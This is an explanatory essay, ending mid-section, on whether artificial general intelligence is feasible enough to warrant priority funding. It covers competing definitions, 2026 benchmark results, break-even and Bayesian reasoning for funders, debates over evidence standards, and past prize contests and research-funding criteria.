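# Is AGI feasible enough to justify priority funding? The evidence skeptics ask for and what would count

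## What AGI, feasibility and priority funding mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one, so governments, research agencies and philanthropists are often asked to give AGI money or attention ahead of other causes, on the grounds that it may be near. Skeptics answer that nobody has shown AGI to be feasible, or at least feasible soon, and that funders should wait for proof.

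People who know the technology well disagree about AGI. Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, described himself in 2026 as "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI "within the next couple years", according to R&D World. The same article quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, who thinks society has placed a "trillion dollar bet" on a confusion about what chatbots do. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no imminent technology, yet attracts private capital and, more worryingly to them, public spending. They are right that the term is vague, and "feasible" is hardly better. Much of the disagreement comes from people using both words in different senses.

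### The technology in dispute

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks: mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters until it predicts the next fragment well. They then train it further on human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

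An agent is such a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model outputs a step, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Researchers call the surrounding software, with its tools, memory and instructions, the harness. They usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems.

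Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling means improving models by using more computation and data with broadly the same methods. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether scaling leads all the way to AGI.

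### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the policy research organisation RAND, points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. One could count hours worked, wages paid or occupations, and get different answers. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has set a lower bar. R&D World reports that he considers AGI already achieved, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

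Surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The core wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). This definition is far more demanding than the charter's because it covers every task rather than most, includes manual work, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

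HLMI also has a weaker meaning. The questionnaire in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The two definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models to draft most of their text, give the strong definition in their summary and the weak one in their second chapter. They later attribute the weak definition to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which used the strong one. A reader who makes the same mistake will take the surveyed researchers' dates for a very high bar as dates for a much lower one, and will think the researchers more pessimistic than they are.

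A stricter tradition defines AGI less by how many tasks a system can do than by how it learns to do them. The system must learn in new situations roughly as people do, and it must keep what it has learned. This second requirement is called continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills during use, after training has ended. Current language models mostly lack this ability because their parameters stay fixed during use, so they rely on notes and the text in their current context.

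Suppose a system writes software as well as an expert but cannot learn a new office job over six months, as a competent new hire would. Apart from any notes it keeps, it is no better at the job after six months than on the first day. Coding alone would not make it AGI under the charter's definition, because software is only part of the economy. But if the developer trained it in advance for accountancy, claims handling and a few hundred other occupations, it might outperform people at most economically valuable work, and so meet that definition, without ever having learned a job by doing it. It would still not meet the strong version of HLMI, because human workers can settle into an unfamiliar workplace and a single failure is enough to rule a system out. Someone who requires human-like learning would also reject it, however many occupations the training covered.

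The evidence worth collecting depends on the definition of AGI. For the charter, it is the share of paid work that agents finish to an acceptable standard. For HLMI, whether a system qualifies depends on its worst results, and its best are nearly irrelevant. For human-like learning, the useful evidence is how the system's work in month six compares with its work in week one.

The nearest existing test of that last ability is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, though it is much shorter. It puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard harness in September 2026, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves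 the model's reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Brockman closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (TechSpot, *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*), but the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

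The result is evidence that a model can adapt to a small, unfamiliar environment, and it counts against the claim that these systems only repeat their training data. But Knoop's caution seems justified, because a game has fixed rules and prompt feedback on success, while an office job involves unwritten expectations, colleagues who change their minds, and mistakes that come to light weeks later.

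For some funding decisions, it hardly matters whether a system counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity, may arrive before AGI by any definition. A system that writes code expertly but cannot learn an office job could still break into computer networks.

### Feasible in what sense

In the weakest sense, AGI is feasible if it is possible in principle. The usual argument for this, which Hanna and Bender quote from a 1956 report by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, is that human beings are "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". If so, general intelligence already exists in a physical object, the brain, and no law of nature forbids a second one. Someone could reject the argument by holding that brains depend on something no digital computer can reproduce. Even if the argument is right, it is little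 help to a funder, just as the sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible but doesn't show whether a particular reactor will generate electricity.

A stronger claim is that developers can reach AGI with known methods, namely language models, more computation and data, and the kinds of further training they already use. Evidence for this claim has to come from those methods. Marcus denies that past gains settle the question. He calls scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data and performance, "empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." His logic is hard to fault, since a regularity can hold for years and then stop. But later results weaken his examples of fading progress, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. This shows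 that progress had not stopped, but does not establish that it will continue as far as AGI.

Most funding requests rest on a third claim, that AGI is reachable by a given date. Near-term AGI can be taken as AGI within about ten years of the decision. This claim does not follow from the one about known methods, because methods that would work eventually may need more chips, power or data than anyone can supply in a decade. Nor does it strictly depend on that claim, because somebody may find a new method in time. If K stands for "known methods suffice", then

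P(AGI by the date) = P(K) × P(by the date, given K) + P(not K) × P(by the date, given not K).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner gives K a probability of 40%, and gives AGI within ten years a 50% chance if K is true and a 10% chance if K is false. The total is 0.20 + 0.06, or 26%. A skeptic who gives K only 10% but accepts the other figures gets 0.05 + 0.09, or 14%. Strong doubt about language models roughly halves the estimate but falls well short of refuting it. Someone who is certain of K but expects slow progress, with a 10% chance of AGI within the decade, has a lower estimate than the skeptic. Marcus favours hybrid systems that combine specialised parts, so an argument against scaling alone does not establish a date before which AGI cannot arrive.

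### What the money is for

Priority funding is money committed ahead of competing uses because AGI may come soon. It can pay for building AGI, preparing for it, or measuring progress towards it, and each purpose requires different evidence.

Funding to build AGI covers the research and infrastructure meant to produce it. The 2024 US proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project" is one example, and Hanna and Bender put the promises behind the Stargate data-centre initiative in the same class. A public funder who backs a particular technical route needs reason to believe that the route works and that public money adds something to what companies already spend. Very strong evidence that AGI is close may therefore weaken the case for public money to build it, since private firms would build it anyway.

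Preparation means safety research, security, new institutions and plans for disrupted labour markets. Whether to fund it depends on how likely anyone is to build AGI by a given date, by any method. A government could be convinced that language models are a poor investment and still want a plan in case it is wrong.

Measurement funding pays for independent tests and monitoring. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions leak into training data and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning top systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. They want evaluation housed outside the companies that build the models, with observable triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. A skeptic can support this spending without conceding anything about AGI, because it would produce the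 evidence skeptics ask for.

Much of the case for preparation treats near-term AGI as a planning assumption, meaning a possibility to prepare for whether or not it is the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues borrow the idea from defence. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability; they ask whether the scenario is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires preparation. How much confidence one needs depends on the action. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and suggests as a trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That threshold is sensible for abandoning one's life's work, but much too high for drafting a contingency plan.

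Calling AGI a planning assumption justifies including it among the contingencies to plan for, but does not settle how much money it should get. Pandemics, wars and financial crises are also plausible and consequential, and a budget cannot put all of them first. Hanna and Bender complain that people who focus on AGI, whether they want to build it or protect against it, would drop other scientific and social work for it. Treating AGI as a planning assumption does not answer that complaint.

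### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Even with a fixed definition, "when AGI arrives" can refer to three events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. They note that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

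Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But getting access to a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around it, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to.

A developer can also hold a capability back. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available in November 2026 but offered Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations it had verified. Customers' use of models also doesn't simply follow benchmark gains. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of its business users, found that weekly requests per active user to its large reasoning models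 rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Across 19 kinds of department, however, the correlation between benchmark gains and growth in each department's share of those requests was only 0.34. With so few departments, chance alone could easily produce a correlation that size.

These dates matter for different budgets. Security measures have to be timed to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely available. Sarma and colleagues think that workforce policy can wait until changes are seen in the labour market.

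### The strongest systems in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. Most of the published scores come from the companies themselves. In the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them, and 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. It scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from freelance projects, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, and 64.9% with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

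OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-stage professional assignments, at a twentieth of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

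Outside comparisons show that the leading models are close. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, launched a new version of its composite index, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a month later Fable 5.2 led at its most expensive setting and shared first place at 62 one setting lower. He found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

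Anthropic's own testing found similar unevenness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's safety documentation on an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in a comment that Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. None of the scores above comes from tracking one system for six months in the same job.

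## How likely AGI must be before priority funding is justified

A simple rule for funding decisions compares a programme's expected benefit with its cost. Let p be the probability of near-term AGI, and B the stakes, meaning the difference in value between an arrival that goes well and one that goes badly. Let d be the share of the stakes that the programme changes, and C its cost. The programme deserves the money if

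p × B × d > C.

Dividing both sides by B × d gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (B × d), above which the programme is worth its cost. This probability can be far below 50%, so the spending can make sense even if AGI is unlikely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government is considering a $1 billion programme of security work and testing. It puts the stakes at $1 trillion if AGI comes and thinks the programme would change 1% of them. The programme would then be worth $10 billion if AGI comes, so the break-even probability is $1 billion ÷ $10 billion, or 10%. In the earlier example, the planner gave AGI within ten years a 26% chance and the skeptic gave it 14%. Both estimates are above 10%, so on these figures both should approve the programme, even though they disagree about language models.

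So far the whole $1 billion counts as lost if AGI does not come. That is usually too harsh, since trained staff and test laboratories have other uses. If half the money keeps its value in that case, the programme breaks even, in billions of dollars, when

10p + 0.5(1 − p) = 1,

which gives p = 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5.3%. Other changes to the invented figures move the bar much further:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
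|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half the money keeps its value without AGI | 5.3% |
| Stakes of $10 trillion | 1% |
| Programme changes 0.1% of the stakes | 100% |
| Best other use of the money returns $3 per dollar | 30% |

The last row applies to priority funding, which has to beat competing uses of the money. The row above it shows how much the result depends on d. If the government has overestimated the programme's effect tenfold, AGI would have to be certain for the programme to break even. Forecasts of p don't help to estimate d. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how outcomes would differ under different choices.

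Money meant to build AGI needs a modified rule, because it is supposed to change p itself. Its value depends on how much it would speed up or improve AGI's arrival compared with private money alone.

### How evidence should change the probability

An observation bears on p only to the extent that it separates a world in which near-term AGI is coming from one in which it is not. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is how much more probable the observation is in the first world than in the second. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

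odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17% (4 ÷ 23). For the example programme, that would turn a refusal into an approval. Someone who starts at 1% would reach only about 4% on the same evidence, and would need a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still make different funding decisions.

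An observation that believers and skeptics consider equally likely has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. Suppose a company announces that its new model beats the old one on a set of exam questions. If people who expect AGI soon gave that a 95% chance, and skeptics did too because companies seldom release models that score worse, then p should stay the same. Similarly, a chatbot's failure on a child's riddle is no evidence against near-term AGI if believers expected such failures as much as skeptics did.

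The estimated probability of near-term AGI should also change when an expected result fails to appear. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of appearing by some date if near-term AGI is coming, and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing the result multiplies the odds of near-term AGI by 4. If the date passes without it, the odds are divided by 4, so a probability of 5% drops to about 1.3%.

Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a probability of 5% to 46%. But scores on two coding benchmarks may both rise because of one improvement in one model, in which case the second score adds almost no evidence.

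Some skeptics object to estimating the probability at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful", since "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They are right that there is no track record, and a starting figure of 5% is a judgement. But a government that accepts the other figures in the example and rejects the programme is acting as if p were below 10%, whether or not it states a number. The lack of data is a better argument for using a range. If p could be anywhere from 12% to 40%, the programme is justified at every value, so a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the range is 2% to 40%, the decision depends on a more precise estimate that nobody can provide, and a programme with a lower break-even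 probability is the safer choice.

### The cost-asymmetry argument

The usual case for preparing now is that too little preparation would cost more than too much. Sarma and colleagues describe this argument and the case against it. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The probability of near-term AGI is too large to ignore.
2. If AGI arrives and nobody has prepared, the losses could be severe. Companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, for instance, or a country might fall behind rivals with a more coherent strategy.
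3. Preparation that starts now would prevent an appreciable part of those losses.
4. If AGI does not arrive until 2050, early preparation will have cost little, because evaluation facilities, technical talent and monitoring stay useful.
5. Governments should therefore prepare now, even if they think near-term AGI unlikely.

Opportunity cost is the most obvious objection. Money and skilled people devoted to a speculative scenario are unavailable for present problems, or for beneficial uses of the AI that already exists. Premature regulation can do further harm. Compliance favours large incumbents over startups, and barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few companies. Nobody can count the research projects that were never started. Sarma and colleagues observe that such losses are diffuse and delayed, so people underrate them next to a vivid catastrophe. If they are right,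 the drawbacks of preparation seem small partly because many of them are hard to see.

A second objection is that preparation may not work. A programme can be well funded and make no difference, in which case d is close to zero. It can also do harm. For example, a badly drafted rule might stop defenders from using AI to protect their networks. If the harm makes d negative, a higher probability of AGI makes the programme worse.

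The effect of preparation also depends on when AGI arrives. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level systems between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not mature in time on that schedule. They take this as a reason to begin immediately and to favour measures that governments can carry out quickly, but it's also a reason to lower d for slow measures. If half of a planner's p falls within the next three years and a new research institute needs six years to become useful, that half of p adds nothing to the case for the institute.

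The argument also seems to justify too much. Sarma and colleagues note that, taken to extremes, it can support almost any level of precautionary spending, because a possible catastrophe can be cited to defend every additional measure. For instance, raising the stakes in the example from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion lowers the break-even probability to 0.01%. Few people could confidently say that p is lower than that.

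Applying the rule to each addition to the budget, rather than to the whole budget, removes part of this problem. If the first $1 billion changes 1% of the stakes and the second changes only 0.2%, the first breaks even at a probability of 10% and the second at 50%. Enormous stakes may therefore justify starting a programme but not expanding it indefinitely. A funder who multiplies a small probability by a huge loss for AGI should do the same for rival causes, such as preventing pandemics and wars. The comparison then depends largely on which programme would achieve more.

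Sarma and colleagues respond to the objections by sorting policies according to how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some investments are worth making whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. For research funders, they include better forecasting and measurement. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to the workforce if it is not.

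This is a good answer to the charge of waste, and it explains why the salvage value in the example matters so much. If all the money kept its value without AGI, the break-even probability would be zero, but the programme would then hardly need AGI to justify it, since supporters could defend it as ordinary public investment. The sorting helps most with programmes that would keep only part of their value, but someone has to estimate how much, and Sarma and colleagues give no such estimates. For security policy, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than building evaluation infrastructure too early. This is the asymmetry argument again, and it is stronger here than in general because testing facilities are fairly cheap and have other uses, but it still assumes that testing would lead somebody to act.

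Their view that workforce policy can wait for changes in the labour market also has a large exception. Retraining capacity, portable benefits and the budget for more generous unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government has to start work on them before it sees mass displacement, even if it doesn't use them until later.

### When waiting is worth it

The choice so far has been between funding a programme now and never funding it. A funder can also wait for better evidence, and sometimes should, even if the programme already passes the rule.

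Take the $1 billion programme again, with no salvage value and p at 12%. Funding it now has an expected net value of 0.12 × $10 billion − $1 billion, or $200 million. Now suppose that researchers will finish an informative test in a year, and that a year's delay cuts the programme's payoff from $10 billion to $9 billion. The test has an 80% chance of a positive result if near-term AGI is coming and a 20% chance if it is not.

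The chance of a positive result is 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.2, or 27.2%. The funder would go ahead after a positive result, which would raise p to about 35%, and keep the money after a negative one, which would lower p to about 3%. The chance that AGI is coming and the test is positive is 9.6%. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.096 × $9 billion − 0.272 × $1 billion, or about $590 million, which is nearly three times the value of acting at once.

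Waiting loses its advantage if delay destroys more than about half of the payoff. It also loses it if the test has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the funder bears the loss from delay and learns nothing. The advantage almost disappears if half the money keeps its value without AGI, because acting now is then worth $640 million and waiting $680 million. Waiting therefore suits large commitments that are hard to recover, such as public money for one technical route to AGI, especially while private companies are testing that route at their own expense. It suits security work less well, since a late start can forfeit most of the benefit.

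Sarma and colleagues think that waiting for experts to agree is not viable, because experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessment instead, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they are wary of trip wires that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated demanding benchmarks, yet no single milestone of this kind dramatically changed policy, and people dispute what such a result means as soon as it appears. This is a fair reason to be cautious about automatic responses, but a funder who postpones a decision without writing down what would change it can go on postponing it indefinitely.

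The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems are gaining capabilities rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

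The programme in the example cost $1 billion and then ended, but an ineffective agency or rule can become entrenched and stay in place for years. Its true cost can therefore exceed its first budget, which strengthens the case for waiting or for starting with something temporary. But waiting produces information only if somebody is collecting it. In the example, a test was already under way. If nobody had paid for one, the funder would have ended the year with the same 12%.

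### How much evidence to demand

A dispute over a Californian bill turned this into a public argument. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with the safety of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A few days earlier, seventeen researchers had similarly argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks in question should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good.

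Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies disclose selectively and some effects are much easier to measure than others. Past safety can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before it broke apart in 1986. They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

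The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that those who ask for evidence of near-term AGI are doing so. The commercial incentives also differ. Tobacco companies gained from doubt about cancer, and AI companies may gain from doubt about the harms of their products, but AI companies also gain when investors and governments believe that AGI is near. Selective disclosure could therefore make AGI look more feasible than it is. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not list. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations but doesn't specify them. Readers should know about such ties, but having them doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

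Casper and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for a funder, between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures and consider the burden small. For example, a company wrongly caught by a registration threshold would have some extra paperwork.

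The two groups disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard only to highly committal policy. They also called for more transparency, said a registry of capable models might help, and wanted early-warning systems as soon as possible. They proposed a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policies, so that people who disagree about the future could still agree on how to respond to each condition. Casper and colleagues find these plans too vague to act on, and say others had arguably already met some of the proposed milestones, including a taxonomy of AI risks.

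There is still disagreement about scientific consensus. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, which presents later work by Bommasani and others, says that policymakers can help form consensus, although divisions among AI researchers make this difficult. Sarma and colleagues think it may come too late to guide the decision. A funder can support efforts to build consensus without delaying other spending until it forms.

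The dispute was about regulation, but the distinction also applies to budgets. Funding for measurement is the counterpart of process regulation, so it is self-defeating to demand proof of near-term AGI before paying for it. Demanding that proof is much more reasonable before spending tens of billions of dollars on one technical approach.

### Paying for arguments that would change a funder's mind

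The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder financed by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said publicly how far its probabilities would have to move to change its plans. It counted AI among its top priorities. In September 2022 Beckstead, who worked there, announced prizes for work that would change the fund's assumptions, and wrote that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The probabilities were his own, and he described them as fair betting odds, not the output of a confirmed statistical model.

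| Claim | Position in 2022 | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Existential catastrophe here means that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential. To count as AGI, AI systems had to power a transformation as profound as if software could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. A published analysis that moved one of the probabilities to a threshold would earn $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for an analysis that moved the probability of AGI by 2043, or of catastrophe, below 3% or above 75%.

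The thresholds can be expressed as likelihood ratios. To lower the fund's estimate from 20% to 10%, an argument has to be 2.25 times as probable if AGI will not arrive by 2043 as if it will. Raising the estimate to 45% takes a ratio of about 3.3 in the other direction. The larger prize required a ratio of about 8 to lower the estimate or 12 to raise it. The fund was therefore asking for a substantial change of mind, but nothing close to proof. Its 20% covered about twenty years, so the figure for the first ten would be lower. The fund had made AI a top priority while thinking that AGI would probably not arrive within two decades.

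The fund would judge the entries itself, which was an obvious weakness because the question was whether the fund had been wrong. To offset this, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term predictions, would independently review some entries. The panel could secure an award of at least $200,000 for an analysis it thought the fund had wrongly denied one of the largest prizes. The process was never properly tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

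Open Philanthropy (2022), another large funder of AI safety work, said it did not want the entrants' effort to be wasted and promised its own contest. It opened the contest in March 2023 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The prizes were much smaller, totalling $225,000 across six essays. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Judges gave two thirds of the mark for changing their beliefs and one third for clarifying concepts.

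According to Open Philanthropy (2023), its panellists began with probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 to anyone who moved its own estimate to either of those figures. The panellists were colleagues with much the same published research to draw on, yet their estimates were as far apart as the Future Fund's two thresholds. Neither funder asked entrants to estimate d, although uncertainty about what grants achieve can matter as much as uncertainty about dates.

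Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 submissions. One of the two first prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within 30 years. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft reports a separate award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. He cautions that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He gives no figures for how much any judge's probability changed.

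## What skeptics and funders ask to see

The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy ran contests that paid for arguments. Most research funders want small-scale results before they pay for a large project, and they have standard ways of asking for them. Skeptics who want proof that AGI is feasible are partly asking why AGI research should be exempt from that requirement.

### How funders judge uncertain projects

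Since 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has scored most applications on the importance of the research and on its rigor and feasibility. Applicants usually support the second score with preliminary data, early results that suggest the method works. In a proposal to build AGI, the useful preliminary data would concern the part most likely to fail. Reviewers would learn little from better coding scores, which everyone expects, and much more from a model that picked up a modest office job over several weeks, kept what it had learned, and then did the same in a second office.

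This standard can keep good ideas from getting funded. In the 1990s reviewers repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó's applications for work on messenger RNA, for which she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. The NIH has an exploratory grant that requires no preliminary data, partly to leave room for untested ideas, but it normally pays at most $275,000 in direct costs over two years.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) takes larger risks. Its programme managers use questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what are the limits? What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost, and how long will it take? What are the midterm and final "exams" to check for success?

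The opening question is hard to answer for an AGI proposal because the term has so many definitions, and the closing question is harder still. For the final exam, evaluators might place the system in a sample of jobs that its developers did not choose and compare its work over six months with that of new employees. The midterm has to come before the funder has spent most of the money, and it must be a test the project could fail. For example, the system might have to be able, within two years, to learn three unfamiliar jobs and do them clearly better in month three than in week one.

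Engineers often use a third tool, NASA's technology readiness levels. The scale runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in actual use. Level 3 is a proof of concept, and level 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions. US law generally requires a major weapons programme to have reached about level 6 before full development begins. A system is only as ready as its least ready essential part. Chips, data centres and chatbots are all at level 9, but lasting learning on the job is perhaps at 3 or 4.

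However, the scale assumes that engineers know which parts the system needs, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over what those parts are. It also doesn't indicate how long the next step will take. A component can go from level 3 to level 6 in a year or stay at level 3 for decades.

These standards apply to funding meant to build something. A programme to protect AI companies from theft should also face Heilmeier's questions, but its final test is whether hired attackers can still break in. To justify the spending, AGI only has to be more likely than the programme's break-even probability.

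### What the atomic bomb's backers knew

People who want a crash programme for AGI often cite the Manhattan Project, which began with a calculation and built the first atomic bombs.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum about uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. When one of its nuclei splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, the reaction keeps growing. Frisch and Peierls took 2.6 centimetres as the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus, and calculated a critical radius of about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. They put the mass of such a sphere at about 600 grams, whereas earlier estimates, for ordinary uranium, had run to tonnes.

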